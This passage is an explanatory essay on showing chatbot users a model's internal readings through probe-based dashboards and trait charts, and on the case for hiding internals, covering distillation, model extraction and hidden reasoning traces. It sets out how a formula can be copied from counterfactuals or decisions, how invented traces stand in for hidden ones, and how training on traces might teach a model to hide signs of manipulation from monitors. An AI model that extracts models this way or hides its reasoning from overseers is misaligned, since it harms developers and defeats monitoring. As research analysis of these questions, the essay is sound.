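Viégas and Wattenberg propose a display beside the chat window that shows the network's representation of the person it is talking to (the user model) and of itself (the system model). They do not want to give users the activations themselves. They compare users to drivers, who need to know a car's speed and fuel level but don't need a diagram of the engine.

The user model might include the user's age or nationality, but also something like an attitude towards the user. Microsoft's Bing chatbot once told a user, "You have not been a good user." If the network contained a negative judgement of that kind, Viégas and Wattenberg would show it with a warning light, like a car's low-fuel light. The system model might show whether the chatbot is writing fiction or fact, or whether it is in a state associated with deception. They use the term "system model" loosely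 and do not mean that the system is conscious. A specialised tool might need other readings, such as a coding assistant's estimate of the programmer's experience.

All this assumes that a neural network contains representations that people can interpret. In 2023 Viégas and Wattenberg called their argument tentative and untested. They had no specific evidence of a user model or a system model in any large system, and they accepted that a language model might be a haphazard collection of statistics. In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) could cite experiments, and they argued that a few important readings may be enough even if people can't interpret most of the network.

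Some proponents of showing users a model's internal readings expect the readings to be wrong sometimes and would show them anyway. A Tesla's screen displays the cars around it, and at traffic lights the displayed cars sometimes jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the car's perception is imperfect. Similarly, a reading that wavered between "adult" and "child" would give the user a reason to state her age.

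Viégas and Wattenberg would still leave some readings off the display. An accurate estimate of programming skill may reassure one user and insult another, and guessing gender automatically causes problems even where gender is relevant. They suggest asking whether each reading is true, necessary and kind. They also concede that someone trying to get harmful text out of a chatbot could use the display to see which messages were working. They think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, and compare the display to a speedometer, which is useful even though it tempts some drivers to test how fast the car will go.

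### How a probe reads an attribute

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a working dashboard called TalkTuner. It reads the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, as the model represents them, from the internals of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. The method has five steps.

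1. Collect conversations with known users. Chen and colleagues could not find real ones with the right labels, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user of a stated type. GPT-4 then guessed the user's type from the text and agreed with the label in 88 per cent of the age conversations, 93 per cent for gender and 95 per cent for socioeconomic status. It could not judge education reliably.
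2. Add an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is". Whatever the model has encoded about age should be easy to find at the point where it would have to supply the next word.
3. Record the activations at that point. Each layer of LLaMa2Chat-13B yields 5,120 numbers.
4. Train a probe for each category, such as "adult", to separate it from the other categories of the same attribute. The probe learns one weight for each of the 5,120 numbers.
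5. In a new conversation, compute every probe's result and display the category with the highest one.

The probe multiplies each activation x by its weight θ, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x₅₁₂₀θ₅₁₂₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If a model had only three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, and an "adult" probe had weights 1, 0.5 and 1, the weighted sum would be 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 2. The sigmoid function σ(2) gives about 0.88, so the display would show "adult" with 88 per cent confidence.

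A probe can succeed by picking up information that the model never uses. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues pushed the activations in ten of the model's layers towards one type of user or the opposite type. For each attribute, they asked the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They then asked GPT-4 to match the answers in each pair to the two types. The directions for this test came from a second set of probes, trained on activations at the end of the user's message, because pushing along those directions changed the answers more reliably.

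| Attribute | Categories | Readings correct on held-out artificial conversations | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | Male, female | 94% | 93% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 97% | 97% |

The directions used for the readings also changed the answers, though less often, in 80 to 93 per cent of cases. The readings are therefore about something that affects what the model writes.

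When asked in the test how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. A traveller who got the second answer could not have told from the text that her supposed income had influenced it, and she would have been misinformed about the available flights.

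### What people made of TalkTuner

Nineteen people then used the system to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with the four readings beside it, and one with controls that let them override a reading and regenerate the answer.

After six turns, the readings matched what participants had reported about their age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues had not asked about socioeconomic status. All 19 participants were adults with at least a college degree and 11 were women, so a display that labelled everyone a college-educated adult woman would have done better, with at least 82 per cent right. Averaged over all turns, including the early ones when the model had little information, the readings were right 70.4 per cent of the time for men and 58.6 per cent for women. One woman said she felt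 a little offended at not being understood.

A dashboard reading that is wrong about the user can still accurately show what the model has inferred. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the display showed that the chatbot had classified him as female, though he had never mentioned his gender. The mistaken reading explained the bad advice, and Chen and colleagues saw the same thing happen several times. If a model is sometimes wrong about its users, a dashboard that always described them correctly would be less useful for explaining bad advice, because it would hide the model's mistakes.

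Using the controls, participants found effects that the researchers had not expected. One participant, who was planning ten days in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three participants got longer and more detailed answers when they set their gender to male than when they set it to female. One of the women said it made her sad that the settings that produced better answers did not match her own profile. Nearly half of the participants found some kind of biased response.

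Five participants said seeing the readings was uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy, some because they thought the information might be used for targeted advertising. Another participant pointed out that a poor person might dislike having to mark herself as poor to correct the model. Participants still strongly wanted to see the user model, rating this 6.11 out of 7 on average. They were mostly uncomfortable that the model made guesses about them at all, which it would do even without the display. One participant said that if the user model was always there, she would rather see and adjust it than have it stay invisible.

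Most of the participants came from science or technology, and all had used chatbots before. Chen and colleagues also did not test how many biases people would have found with a simpler method. A user of any chatbot can write "I'm on a tight budget" and see whether her itinerary shrinks. The display helps by showing users what to vary. Few people would think to test whether the chatbot's guess about their income affects the flights it mentions.

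### Showing how the chatbot itself will behave

Later studies examined the system model. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write the system prompt, or standing instructions, for a chatbot that would give emotional support. About half of them saw a circular chart of traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The values came from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, after it had processed the participant's prompt.

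If the chart was right, people were poor judges of what their instructions would do. Their predictions differed significantly from the chart's readings for 11 of the 15 traits that Karny and colleagues could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty than the chart showed, and less sycophancy. They rated their wish to use the chart again at 6.05 out of 7, but it made no measurable difference to how often they revised their instructions, what kind of chatbot they ended up with, or how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour. People who saw the chart did report more trust in their chatbot at the end (5.60 out of 7, against 5.13 for those who didn't), and raising trust without changing anything else could do harm.

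The same researchers got a better result the following year in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a chart that could track six traits over a whole conversation: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

To find the direction for sycophancy, for example, they had the model answer 40 questions under five prompts that called for sycophancy and five that called for honesty. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a vector v. When a user sent a message, they took the activations a at its last token (a word or piece of a word), just before the model began to reply, and calculated

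s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

The score s is the length of a in the direction of v, as a multiple of v's length. If v is (2, 0, 1) and a is (1, 4, 0.5), then a · v = 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5 and ‖v‖² = 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, so s is 0.5. The 4 in the middle of a doesn't affect s, because v is zero there. A real score also leaves out most of what is in the activations. Karny and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that people could compare one trait with another.

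The 246 participants each had two ten-minute conversations. Nobody saw a chart during the first. For the second, 81 people again saw none, 85 saw a chart computed once from the system prompt, and 80 saw one that changed after every message, with a history of each trait and a signal marking the biggest swing. Afterwards they rated the chatbot on all six traits. Their error was the typical gap between those ratings and the model's average scores over the conversation:

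error = √( (1/6) Σ (rating − score)² )

In the first conversation, people's ratings after ten minutes of chatting were further from the scores than their predictions beforehand. The error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 with an ordinary assistant persona and from 0.63 to 0.71 with one designed for role play. In the second conversation, errors were 0.36 standard deviations smaller for people with either chart than for people without one, and 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the changing chart than with the fixed one. These effects were modest and came mainly from the role-play persona, whose behaviour was harder to predict.

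The charts may also have limited overconfidence. By the end of the study, people without a chart believed they had become better at predicting the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, although their ratings didn't justify that belief. People with a chart showed no such rise. The evidence is weak because the 0.41-point rise was barely statistically significant.

### Whether the readings are right

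The 2026 study marked participants against the same internal scores that the chart displayed, so only participants with a chart had seen the figures that determined their marks. Karny and colleagues reply that the changing chart showed one moment at a time, so participants had to form their own overall judgement. That is fair, but the study shows only that people can learn from the chart what it measures, not whether it measures the chatbot's real behaviour.

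One participant, identified only as P224, asked the role-play chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 glanced at the chart, decided to judge by the replies, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score had been negative on every turn, averaging −0.38, so the study counted this as one of the worst performances.

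Karny and colleagues treat the case as a failure to use the display, although they accept that the replies seemed supportive on the surface. The activations may have contained a coldness that would have come out later. The score may equally have been wrong for this kind of conversation, in which case P224 was right to ignore it. To find out, someone would have to test whether the score predicts behaviour that careful readers of the conversation miss.

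Karny and colleagues' checks do not go that far. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write system prompts calling for each trait at levels from 1 to 10, and the requested level explained at least 90 per cent of the variation in the scores. Three people rated a tenth of the prompts and came within about one point of the intended level on average. These results show that the score responds to instructions. In simulated conversations, messages written to draw out sycophancy raised its score by only 0.06 with the assistant persona, on a scale that runs to 1, while messages written to draw out empathy raised its score by 0.66. In the 2025 study, the requested level explained just 34 per cent of the variation for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Sycophancy and hallucination are probably the traits users would most like to be warned about, but their readings look the least dependable.

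TalkTuner's evidence is stronger on this point, because Chen and colleagues showed that changing the model's internal state changed its answers. But their labels depend on the quality of the artificial conversations behind them. The "lower socioeconomic status" label is based on what GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat wrote when prompted to imagine such a user, so it could reflect a stereotype. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

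Developers could instead train models to describe their own workings truthfully, so that users would not need a display. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to describe in words what activates particular features inside it. Its descriptions scored an average of 76 out of 100 when a language model compared them with reference descriptions. Copying the description of the most similar known feature scored 58.5. A Llama model almost nine times as large, trained on the same task, scored between 64 and 74, which suggests that a model has some advantage in describing itself. Li and colleagues also trained models to predict whether removing part of a question, such as a hint, would change the answer, which comes close to explaining that part's effect.

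If this works on a large scale, it would weaken the argument from false self-reports. Reading internals would still be necessary, because researchers had to measure them first to know which descriptions were true. Telling a user why she got a particular answer also takes more than describing a feature.

### From small open models to commercial chatbots

The models in these user studies had 3 to 13 billion parameters. Researchers chose them because anyone can download the weights and record the activations, and because models of this size run fast enough for a live display. Karny and colleagues warn that their trait vectors, and perhaps their findings about users, apply only to Llama-3.1-8B.

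Size alone is probably not the main obstacle. Anthropic's researchers have traced some of the internal steps one of its Claude 3.5 models takes to answer questions. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first arrived at Texas and then at Austin. However, *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Anthropic method produced interpretable results for only about 35 per cent of prompts and struggled with long ones. A chatbot user would need a method that works on most of her messages.

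Commercial chatbots also surround the model with hidden instructions, stored memories and search tools. The model's guess about a user's age might come from something she wrote months ago. A probe trained on short invented conversations has had no training on such cases, and these studies didn't test one on them. Only the company could run that test, since outsiders cannot record a closed model's activations.

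### Whether seeing more improves judgement

Reasoning traces are the internals that ordinary users see most often, though some companies hide them to protect their models. A 2026 study by Karny and colleagues reviews research that gives limited support for showing them. Visible reasoning made people more trusting, more confident and more willing to take advice when the reasoning was correct. But their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, and less on the quality of the reasoning. In other research, explanations raised trust even when they did not accurately describe what the model had done.

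Pafla and colleagues cite a series of experiments in which explanations made people rely on a system too much. Some participants abandoned a right answer after reading a persuasive justification for a wrong one. This can easily happen with a reasoning trace, because the text is fluent but may not describe the model's real computation.

A gauge might do less harm than a written explanation because it contains no argument. Viégas and Wattenberg favour plain dials partly because dials remind users that they are dealing with a machine. The results so far are mixed. TalkTuner users appropriately trusted the chatbot more when it was right about them and less when they caught it stereotyping. In Karny and colleagues' 2025 study, the chart raised users' trust but didn't improve anything else the study measured.

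Teaching people how a model works is a more ambitious use of internals. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets non-experts run two research techniques in a web browser. The first translates the activations at each layer into the words they are closest to, so that a user can watch a prediction form. The second copies an activation from one prompt into another. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", a model continues with "Rome". If the user drags one activation over from the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model continues with "Paris". The change shows that the model used the information in that activation, which the user could not have learned just from seeing that the information was there.

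Lincroft and colleagues then ran a trial comparing PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to how language models are built, among 61 people with no formal background in AI. On average, PatchLens users answered 7.44 of 13 questions correctly, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.66. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (from 2.78 fewer correct answers for PatchLens users to 0.34 more) rules out any sizeable advantage for PatchLens on this test. PatchLens users found their tool less mentally demanding, and 21 of 32 wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. But they rated their understanding above their actual accuracy on six of nine topics, while the other group did so on one.

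It is also unclear whether knowing more about the mechanism would help people use a chatbot. Lincroft and colleagues mention two trials with conflicting results. Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson on how a model works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting wrong recommendations, and led them to ignore more of the right ones. Clerc and colleagues found that a two-hour workshop made students better at judging answers. None of the studies described here measured whether people who saw a model's internals made better decisions about their trip, health or money.

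### The objection that understanding comes from use

Pafla and colleagues think access to a system's internal states doesn't give people an understanding of it. In their view, people understand a system when they can act on it, predict what will happen, and sort out problems together with others.

A hypothetical clinic uses a simple score to decide whether a patient with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. An abnormal heart trace adds 1, a raised level of troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) adds 1, an age over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. The threshold is 2. A nurse enters an abnormal trace for a patient over 65 and gets 1.5. The blood test then shows raised troponin, which brings the score to 2.5, so the patient sees a cardiologist that day. Any doctor can see which entry changed the decision. The clinic later adds a chatbot,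 and staff give it the same information. When a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it answers that this depends on the overall picture. The chatbot can give many reasons for its advice, but the doctor can't test any of them.

The clinic's formula is itself a mechanism that everyone in the clinic can see, so the example doesn't support secrecy. It works because the formula is small and its terms are ones doctors already use. A language model has no such terms ready to display, so someone has to create them, as Anthropic's researchers did when they grouped features by hand and gave the groups names like "capital". Pafla and colleagues warn that people may impose their own categories on a model and then mistake them for discoveries about it.

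This criticism applies to any display that only shows a score. It is weaker against TalkTuner, whose users could change a setting and see the effect on the answer. Pafla and colleagues themselves regard editable internal representations as promising. The control is cruder than the clinic's score, since nobody could have predicted that a lower income would shorten a holiday by two days. But the user could discover this effect and object to it, which she could not have done from the itinerary alone.

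### Who chooses the readings

TalkTuner shows four attributes, drawn from thousands of numbers at every layer. The 2026 chart shows six traits. A company could offer displays like these without releasing raw activations, which an outsider may be able to use to reconstruct what the user typed. The displays therefore carry much less risk than the phrase "showing internals" suggests.

Choosing what to display also brings back the problem of the lender that told a man about his income but not his postcode. Whoever builds the display decides what goes on it, so a company could show a user her presumed age and leave out its model's estimate of how easily she gives in to a sales pitch, and she would have no way of knowing that the second estimate existed.

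Because Meta published the weights of LLaMa2Chat, other laboratories can check Chen and colleagues' readings by training their own probes and comparing the results. If a closed chatbot shows a user "adult, 88 per cent", she has to take the company's word that the number came from the model.

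## The case for withholding internals to protect the model

Somebody outside the company would have to see a closed chatbot's activations to check what it has inferred about a user. Developers argue that competitors can use such access to copy a model cheaply, and that the copies lack the original's safeguards. Secrecy may also make it harder for attackers to find a model's weaknesses.

### What developers want to protect

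Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes the first two arguments at length. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. A competitor that distils another company's model without permission gets that model's abilities much sooner and more cheaply than by doing the research itself. The company that paid for the research is then less likely to earn the money back, and has less reason to pay for more.

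Someone can distil a model from its answers alone, but a student model usually learns more from the original model's internals. If the original answers a maths problem with "−1/3", a student trained on that answer learns one fact. Training on the full reasoning trace can also teach it a method that it can apply to other problems. Weights are more valuable still, because anyone who has them has the model and doesn't need to distil it.

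The second argument is that copies of a model may be less safe than the original. Anthropic builds safeguards to stop people using its models to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and it considers illicitly distilled copies unlikely to keep them. This is plausible, since a competitor chooses which outputs to train on and has more use for good answers than for refusals. A copy also lacks any separate program that the original company uses to screen messages. If the competitor publishes the copy's weights, nobody can withdraw them. Anthropic adds that authoritarian governments could use such copies for surveillance and cyber operations, and that distillation helps Chinese laboratories get around American export limits on advanced chips.

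The risk that a copied model will lack safeguards may matter even to people who don't care about Anthropic's revenue. However, it is a reason against disclosure only where copying gives the copier a dangerous ability they would otherwise have lacked, because a laboratory that trains a model from scratch can also leave out the safeguards.

Another argument for secrecy, which Anthropic's post does not make, is that it keeps attackers from finding weaknesses. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) oppose secrecy but state this argument fairly in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*. They concede that if a company gives a system the best available defences and then keeps its design secret, attackers may have more trouble finding weaknesses, because they first have to work out how the system works. Keeping an AI model's weights secret has a further advantage, because someone who has them can test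 the model in private for as long as she likes, while someone who uses the company's interface leaves records, and the company can close her account.

### Copying the toy lender

All this assumes that a competitor can't easily copy a model without seeing its internals. To test that with the toy lender, suppose a copier knows that the lender's formula is a weighted sum, but not the weights or the pass mark. She submits an application with the same details as the refused applicant's: 2,000 euros a month, one missed payment and three years at the address.

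If the lender returns the gradient, she reads off 2, −3 and 1, which are the weights. She still has to find the pass mark.

Suppose the lender keeps the gradient secret and sends three exact counterfactuals instead. The application would have succeeded with 1,000 euros more a month, with two-thirds of a missed payment fewer, or with two more years at the address. Each change makes up the same shortfall, which the copier can call s:

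income weight × 1 = s

missed-payment weight × (−2/3) = s

address weight × 2 = s

The weights are therefore s, −3s/2 and s/2, which are in the ratio 2 to −3 to 1. She doesn't know s, but she doesn't need it, because it cancels out of the rule for approval:

(income − 2) − 1.5 × (missed payments − 1) + 0.5 × (years − 3) ≥ 1

This rule gives the same decision as the lender's formula for every applicant. For someone with 3,500 euros a month, two missed payments and four years at his address, the lender computes 7 − 6 + 4 = 5 and refuses the loan. The copier computes 1.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is below 1, and also refuses it. Unlike the gradient, the counterfactuals reveal the position of the pass mark.

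This way of copying the model works only if the counterfactuals are exact. If the letter said "no missed payments" when a smaller improvement would be enough, the copier would estimate the weight on missed payments as −2 instead of −3 and get some decisions wrong.

A lender that answers only "approved" or "refused" still leaks the formula, but more slowly. The copier knows that an income of 2,000 euros fails, and finds that 10,000 euros succeeds. She tries 6,000, 4,000 and 3,000, which all succeed, then 2,500, which fails. Each answer halves the range that contains the boundary. After ten answers the range is 8,000 ÷ 1,024, or about 8 euros. Ten more queries locate the boundary for missed payments to within a thousandth of a payment, and another ten locate the one for years at the address to within four days. About 30 queries therefore give her nearly the same three numbers as the refusal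 letter.

Effect explanations also leak the model, and so do decisions alone. The three counterfactuals reveal the whole formula to a copier limited to one application, but they add almost nothing to what she could learn from the decisions on 30. A lender that sends exact counterfactuals therefore protects very little by keeping its formula secret. Withholding both makes copying take about 30 times as many applications, which may be enough protection in practice, since inventing 30 loan applicants is laborious and probably fraudulent.

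Some more complicated models are just as exposed. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of threshold questions, such as whether income is at least 2,500 euros and, if so, whether there are fewer than two missed payments. The smallest change that reverses a tree's decision always ends exactly on one of its thresholds, so a counterfactual reveals that threshold exactly, while yes-or-no answers only narrow it down. If the copier can also ask for the smallest change within limits that she sets, she can copy all of the tree's decisions. Each time she learns a threshold, she divides the possible applicants at that point and asks about each group separately, until no change within a group would alter the result. Because a tree has a finite number of thresholds, she ends up with an exact copy of its decisions. This method may not copy a neural network exactly, because the network's boundary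 may curve, and no finite list of thresholds describes a curve.

### Experiments on larger models

The survey by Oksuz and colleagues summarises the best-known experiments of this kind, which are several years old and used models that are tiny by current standards. Milli and colleagues (2019) copied a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits. Their copy reached 95 per cent accuracy with 10 gradient queries, whereas a copy made from the network's labels alone needed 1,000. Gradients required fewer queries mainly because each one is a much longer reply. The images have 784 pixels, so one gradient contains at least 784 numbers, while a label is a single digit.

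Milli and colleagues also proved a result for networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one set of internal units between input and output. If the network has d inputs and h internal units, the number of gradient queries a copier needs grows in proportion to h log h. With labels alone, the number grows at least in proportion to d × h. For 784 inputs and 100 units, h log h is about 460 and d × h is 78,400. These figures leave out constant factors, and the proof assumes the units are independent of one another. Because h log h does not depend on the number of inputs, gradients give the copier a larger advantage when the model has more inputs.

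Aïvodji and colleagues (2020) used counterfactuals to copy models trained on American census data. After 1,000 queries, their copy agreed with the original on about 93 per cent of cases. They assumed the copier knew how common each value was in the population, although counterfactuals still helped without that knowledge. Roughly three-quarters of the people in the dataset are in the same income class, so a copy that gave everyone the same answer could also have scored well. Even so, 93 per cent agreement may be enough for a competitor who wants to know a lender's general policy.

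Copying a model takes many more queries when the model is complex. Miura and colleagues copied a classifier that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes. With gradient explanations, their copy reached 81 per cent accuracy after 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for a method without explanations. That is an eighth as many queries, but still 250,000 times the ten that sufficed for handwritten digits.

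The type of explanation also matters. An earlier method by Oksuz and colleagues needed only 100 queries to copy a simple model of breast cancer data very closely, but explanations that scored individual pixels did not help it copy image models. Yan and colleagues found that even when a company withheld explanations, attackers who computed their own from the model's predictions kept part of the advantage that explanations provide.

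A competitor can match a chatbot by building its own model that does the same work, without recovering the chatbot's billions of weights. Reasoning traces are the most useful internals for building such a model.

### What companies show of a model's reasoning

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw trace and showed users a summary. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the trace as considerations behind the decision.

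Another reason for hiding traces is monitoring, which has little to do with competitors. OpenAI hoped to read traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. A trace is useful evidence of this only if the model writes it freely. If OpenAI trained the model to keep its traces polite and compliant, the model might learn to leave out those signs while still behaving badly. But OpenAI did not want to show users text that it had not trained to follow its policies, so it left the traces untrained and hid them.

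This is a good reason not to show raw traces to every user, provided the company monitors the traces and they describe what the model is doing, a condition OpenAI stated explicitly. It is not a reason to hide traces from an outside examiner, because letting an examiner read them would not pressure the company to tidy them up. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces from users had disadvantages, and it tried to compensate by training o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

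Some developers objected at once. Willison, who builds software on language models, was unhappy with the policy. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training on OpenAI's reasoning.

OpenAI's later technical documents give briefer reasons. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* presents summaries as a safety measure. OpenAI also limits how developers can reuse hidden reasoning in later requests, and its current guide to reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2, calls these limits "safeguards against distillation". According to its guide to the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, Google also offers summaries of the model's "raw thoughts" but not the thoughts themselves.

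| Company | What a developer can see | Reason in the developer guide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary on request, in some cases only after OpenAI has verified the developer's organisation | Protection against distillation, for the limits on reuse |
| Anthropic | A summary or an empty field; several recent models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer | "Preventing misuse" |
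| Google | A summary on request | None |

All three companies charge developers for the full hidden reasoning, not the summary, so developers pay for text they cannot read. Their users see at most the summary that developers pass on. Reasoning traces may also repeat private information, which gives companies a separate reason to be careful with them.

### The campaigns Anthropic alleges

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller allegedly ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary requests.

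| Company | Alleged exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censor-friendly alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably for training DeepSeek's own models to steer away from censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and use of tools |

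Anthropic attributed the campaigns "with high confidence" using IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases information from other companies. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still active, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic, which made the allegations, has a commercial interest in the outcome, and its post describes the types of evidence without publishing the records. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, placed the accusation in a long-running debate about what separates fraud from standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, but alleges that the companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions and used the results to compete with it.

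If the allegations are true, there is demand for hidden reasoning. DeepSeek allegedly prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. Moonshot allegedly tried, in a later phase, to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. But about four-fifths of the alleged exchanges belong to the MiniMax campaign, which Anthropic says targeted coding and tool use. Hiding internals doesn't protect that kind of output, because customers have to see the code they pay for. Anthropic therefore also relies on detecting suspicious patterns of use, checking who its customers are, and sharing information with other companies.

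### How much a hidden trace protects

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether hiding a trace stops competitors from using a model to teach reasoning. Their target was GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI that returns an answer and a summary. The experiment had three stages:

1. They took reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1, which shows them openly, and trained a separate model to reconstruct a full trace from a question, an answer and a summary.
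2. They put 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini, at a cost of $173.28, and had the separate model write a plausible trace for each answer.
3. They trained a small student model on these invented traces and tested it.

The invented traces only had to be good training material and did not have to match what GPT-5.4 mini had written. The table gives the results for one student model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on MATH500, a test of 500 competition math problems.

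| What the student was trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing further (the model as released) | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers with invented traces | 52.4% |
| R1's own traces and answers | 59.6% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the difference between 16.4 and 52.4 per cent, which shows that a copier can turn poor training material into good material without ever seeing the hidden trace. But this 36-point difference overstates the copier's gain. Training on the answers and summaries made the student far worse than it was at the start, so the improvement over the original student is about 10 points.

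This student also learned more from R1's own traces than from the invented ones, so a copier with access to R1 would have gained nothing here by querying OpenAI's model. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini score almost the same on MATH500 (91.6 and 91.4 per cent), which makes this result less surprising. A second student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, did slightly better with the invented traces, scoring 76.0 per cent compared with 72.2 per cent with R1's. Zhang and colleagues expect the technique to help most when the target is much stronger than any model the copier already has.

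Another of their experiments shows more clearly what hiding a trace achieves. This time they treated R1 as the target, so that they could compare invented traces with real ones, and the copier had only a much weaker model to learn from. The Qwen student started at 28.3 per cent on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. Real traces raised its score to 43.7 per cent, compared with 36.3 per cent for traces invented from answers and summaries and 29.7 per cent for traces invented from answers alone. Hiding the trace therefore cut the student's gain roughly in half, from 15.4 points to 8.0, and hiding the summary as well cut it to 1.4.

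Traces invented with the help of the summary were as useful to the Llama student as real ones (24.2 against 23.8 per cent), while those invented without it were no use at all. In this experiment, then, much of the leak came from the summary, which is the only part of the reasoning that companies let users see. Leaving the field empty by default does little to change this, since a copier can ask for the summary.

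These experiments used student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and at most 25,000 queries, so the results may not apply to a large laboratory that could use millions. More queries improved Qwen's score on MATH500, from 67.0 per cent with 5,000 to 80.8 per cent with 15,000.

Companies may also fail to keep reasoning traces hidden. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reported that hidden traces had been recovered from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it proposed fixes.

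### Models that anyone can download

R1 was useful to Zhang and colleagues because anyone can download it and read its traces. Models like it may leave closed companies with less to protect. In their tests, R1 matched GPT-5.4 mini in mathematics and beat it by 2 points on JEEBench and by 8 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. However, GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, so these scores do not show how far downloadable models are behind the best closed ones.

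The safety argument in particular is weaker if closed models are just a short time ahead of downloadable ones. Withholding a closed model's internals then only delays the danger, because someone can soon download a nearly equal model and remove its safeguards. The delay can still be valuable because it gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find in their software, and it lets a company sell a better product than anyone can download.

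Closed developers can interpret a short lead differently. DeepSeek, which makes R1, is one of the companies Anthropic accuses. If such companies catch up by copying closed models, a short lead is a sign that protection has been too weak, and publishing traces or weights would shrink it further. If they would catch up anyway, secrecy harms users considerably and achieves little. Anthropic asserts that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but does not estimate how large that part is. Test scores cannot answer this question, because they measure the gap between models and not how a company caught up.

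OpenAI does not seem to regard raw reasoning as too dangerous for anyone to see. Its downloadable gpt-oss models produce raw traces that anyone who runs them can read, but according to the same guide, its hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". The difference fits the competitive reason for withholding traces better than the safety reason. This evidence isn't conclusive, because gpt-oss is older and weaker than the company's best models, and its traces probably contain less that could do harm.

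### The lesson from computer security

In computer security, companies have long claimed that secrecy would protect their products. The usual reply goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Hall and colleagues apply the 140 years of experience since then to AI.

Critics of secrecy object to relying on it, though they accept that hiding a design can help. A company that depends on secrecy may feel safer than it is, and it loses the help of outsiders who would have found mistakes. If it silences researchers who find a flaw, the flaw remains for attackers to find. Over several decades, many software companies went from threatening people who reported flaws to paying them. Researchers now usually tell the company first and publish after a delay, so that it has time to fix the flaw.

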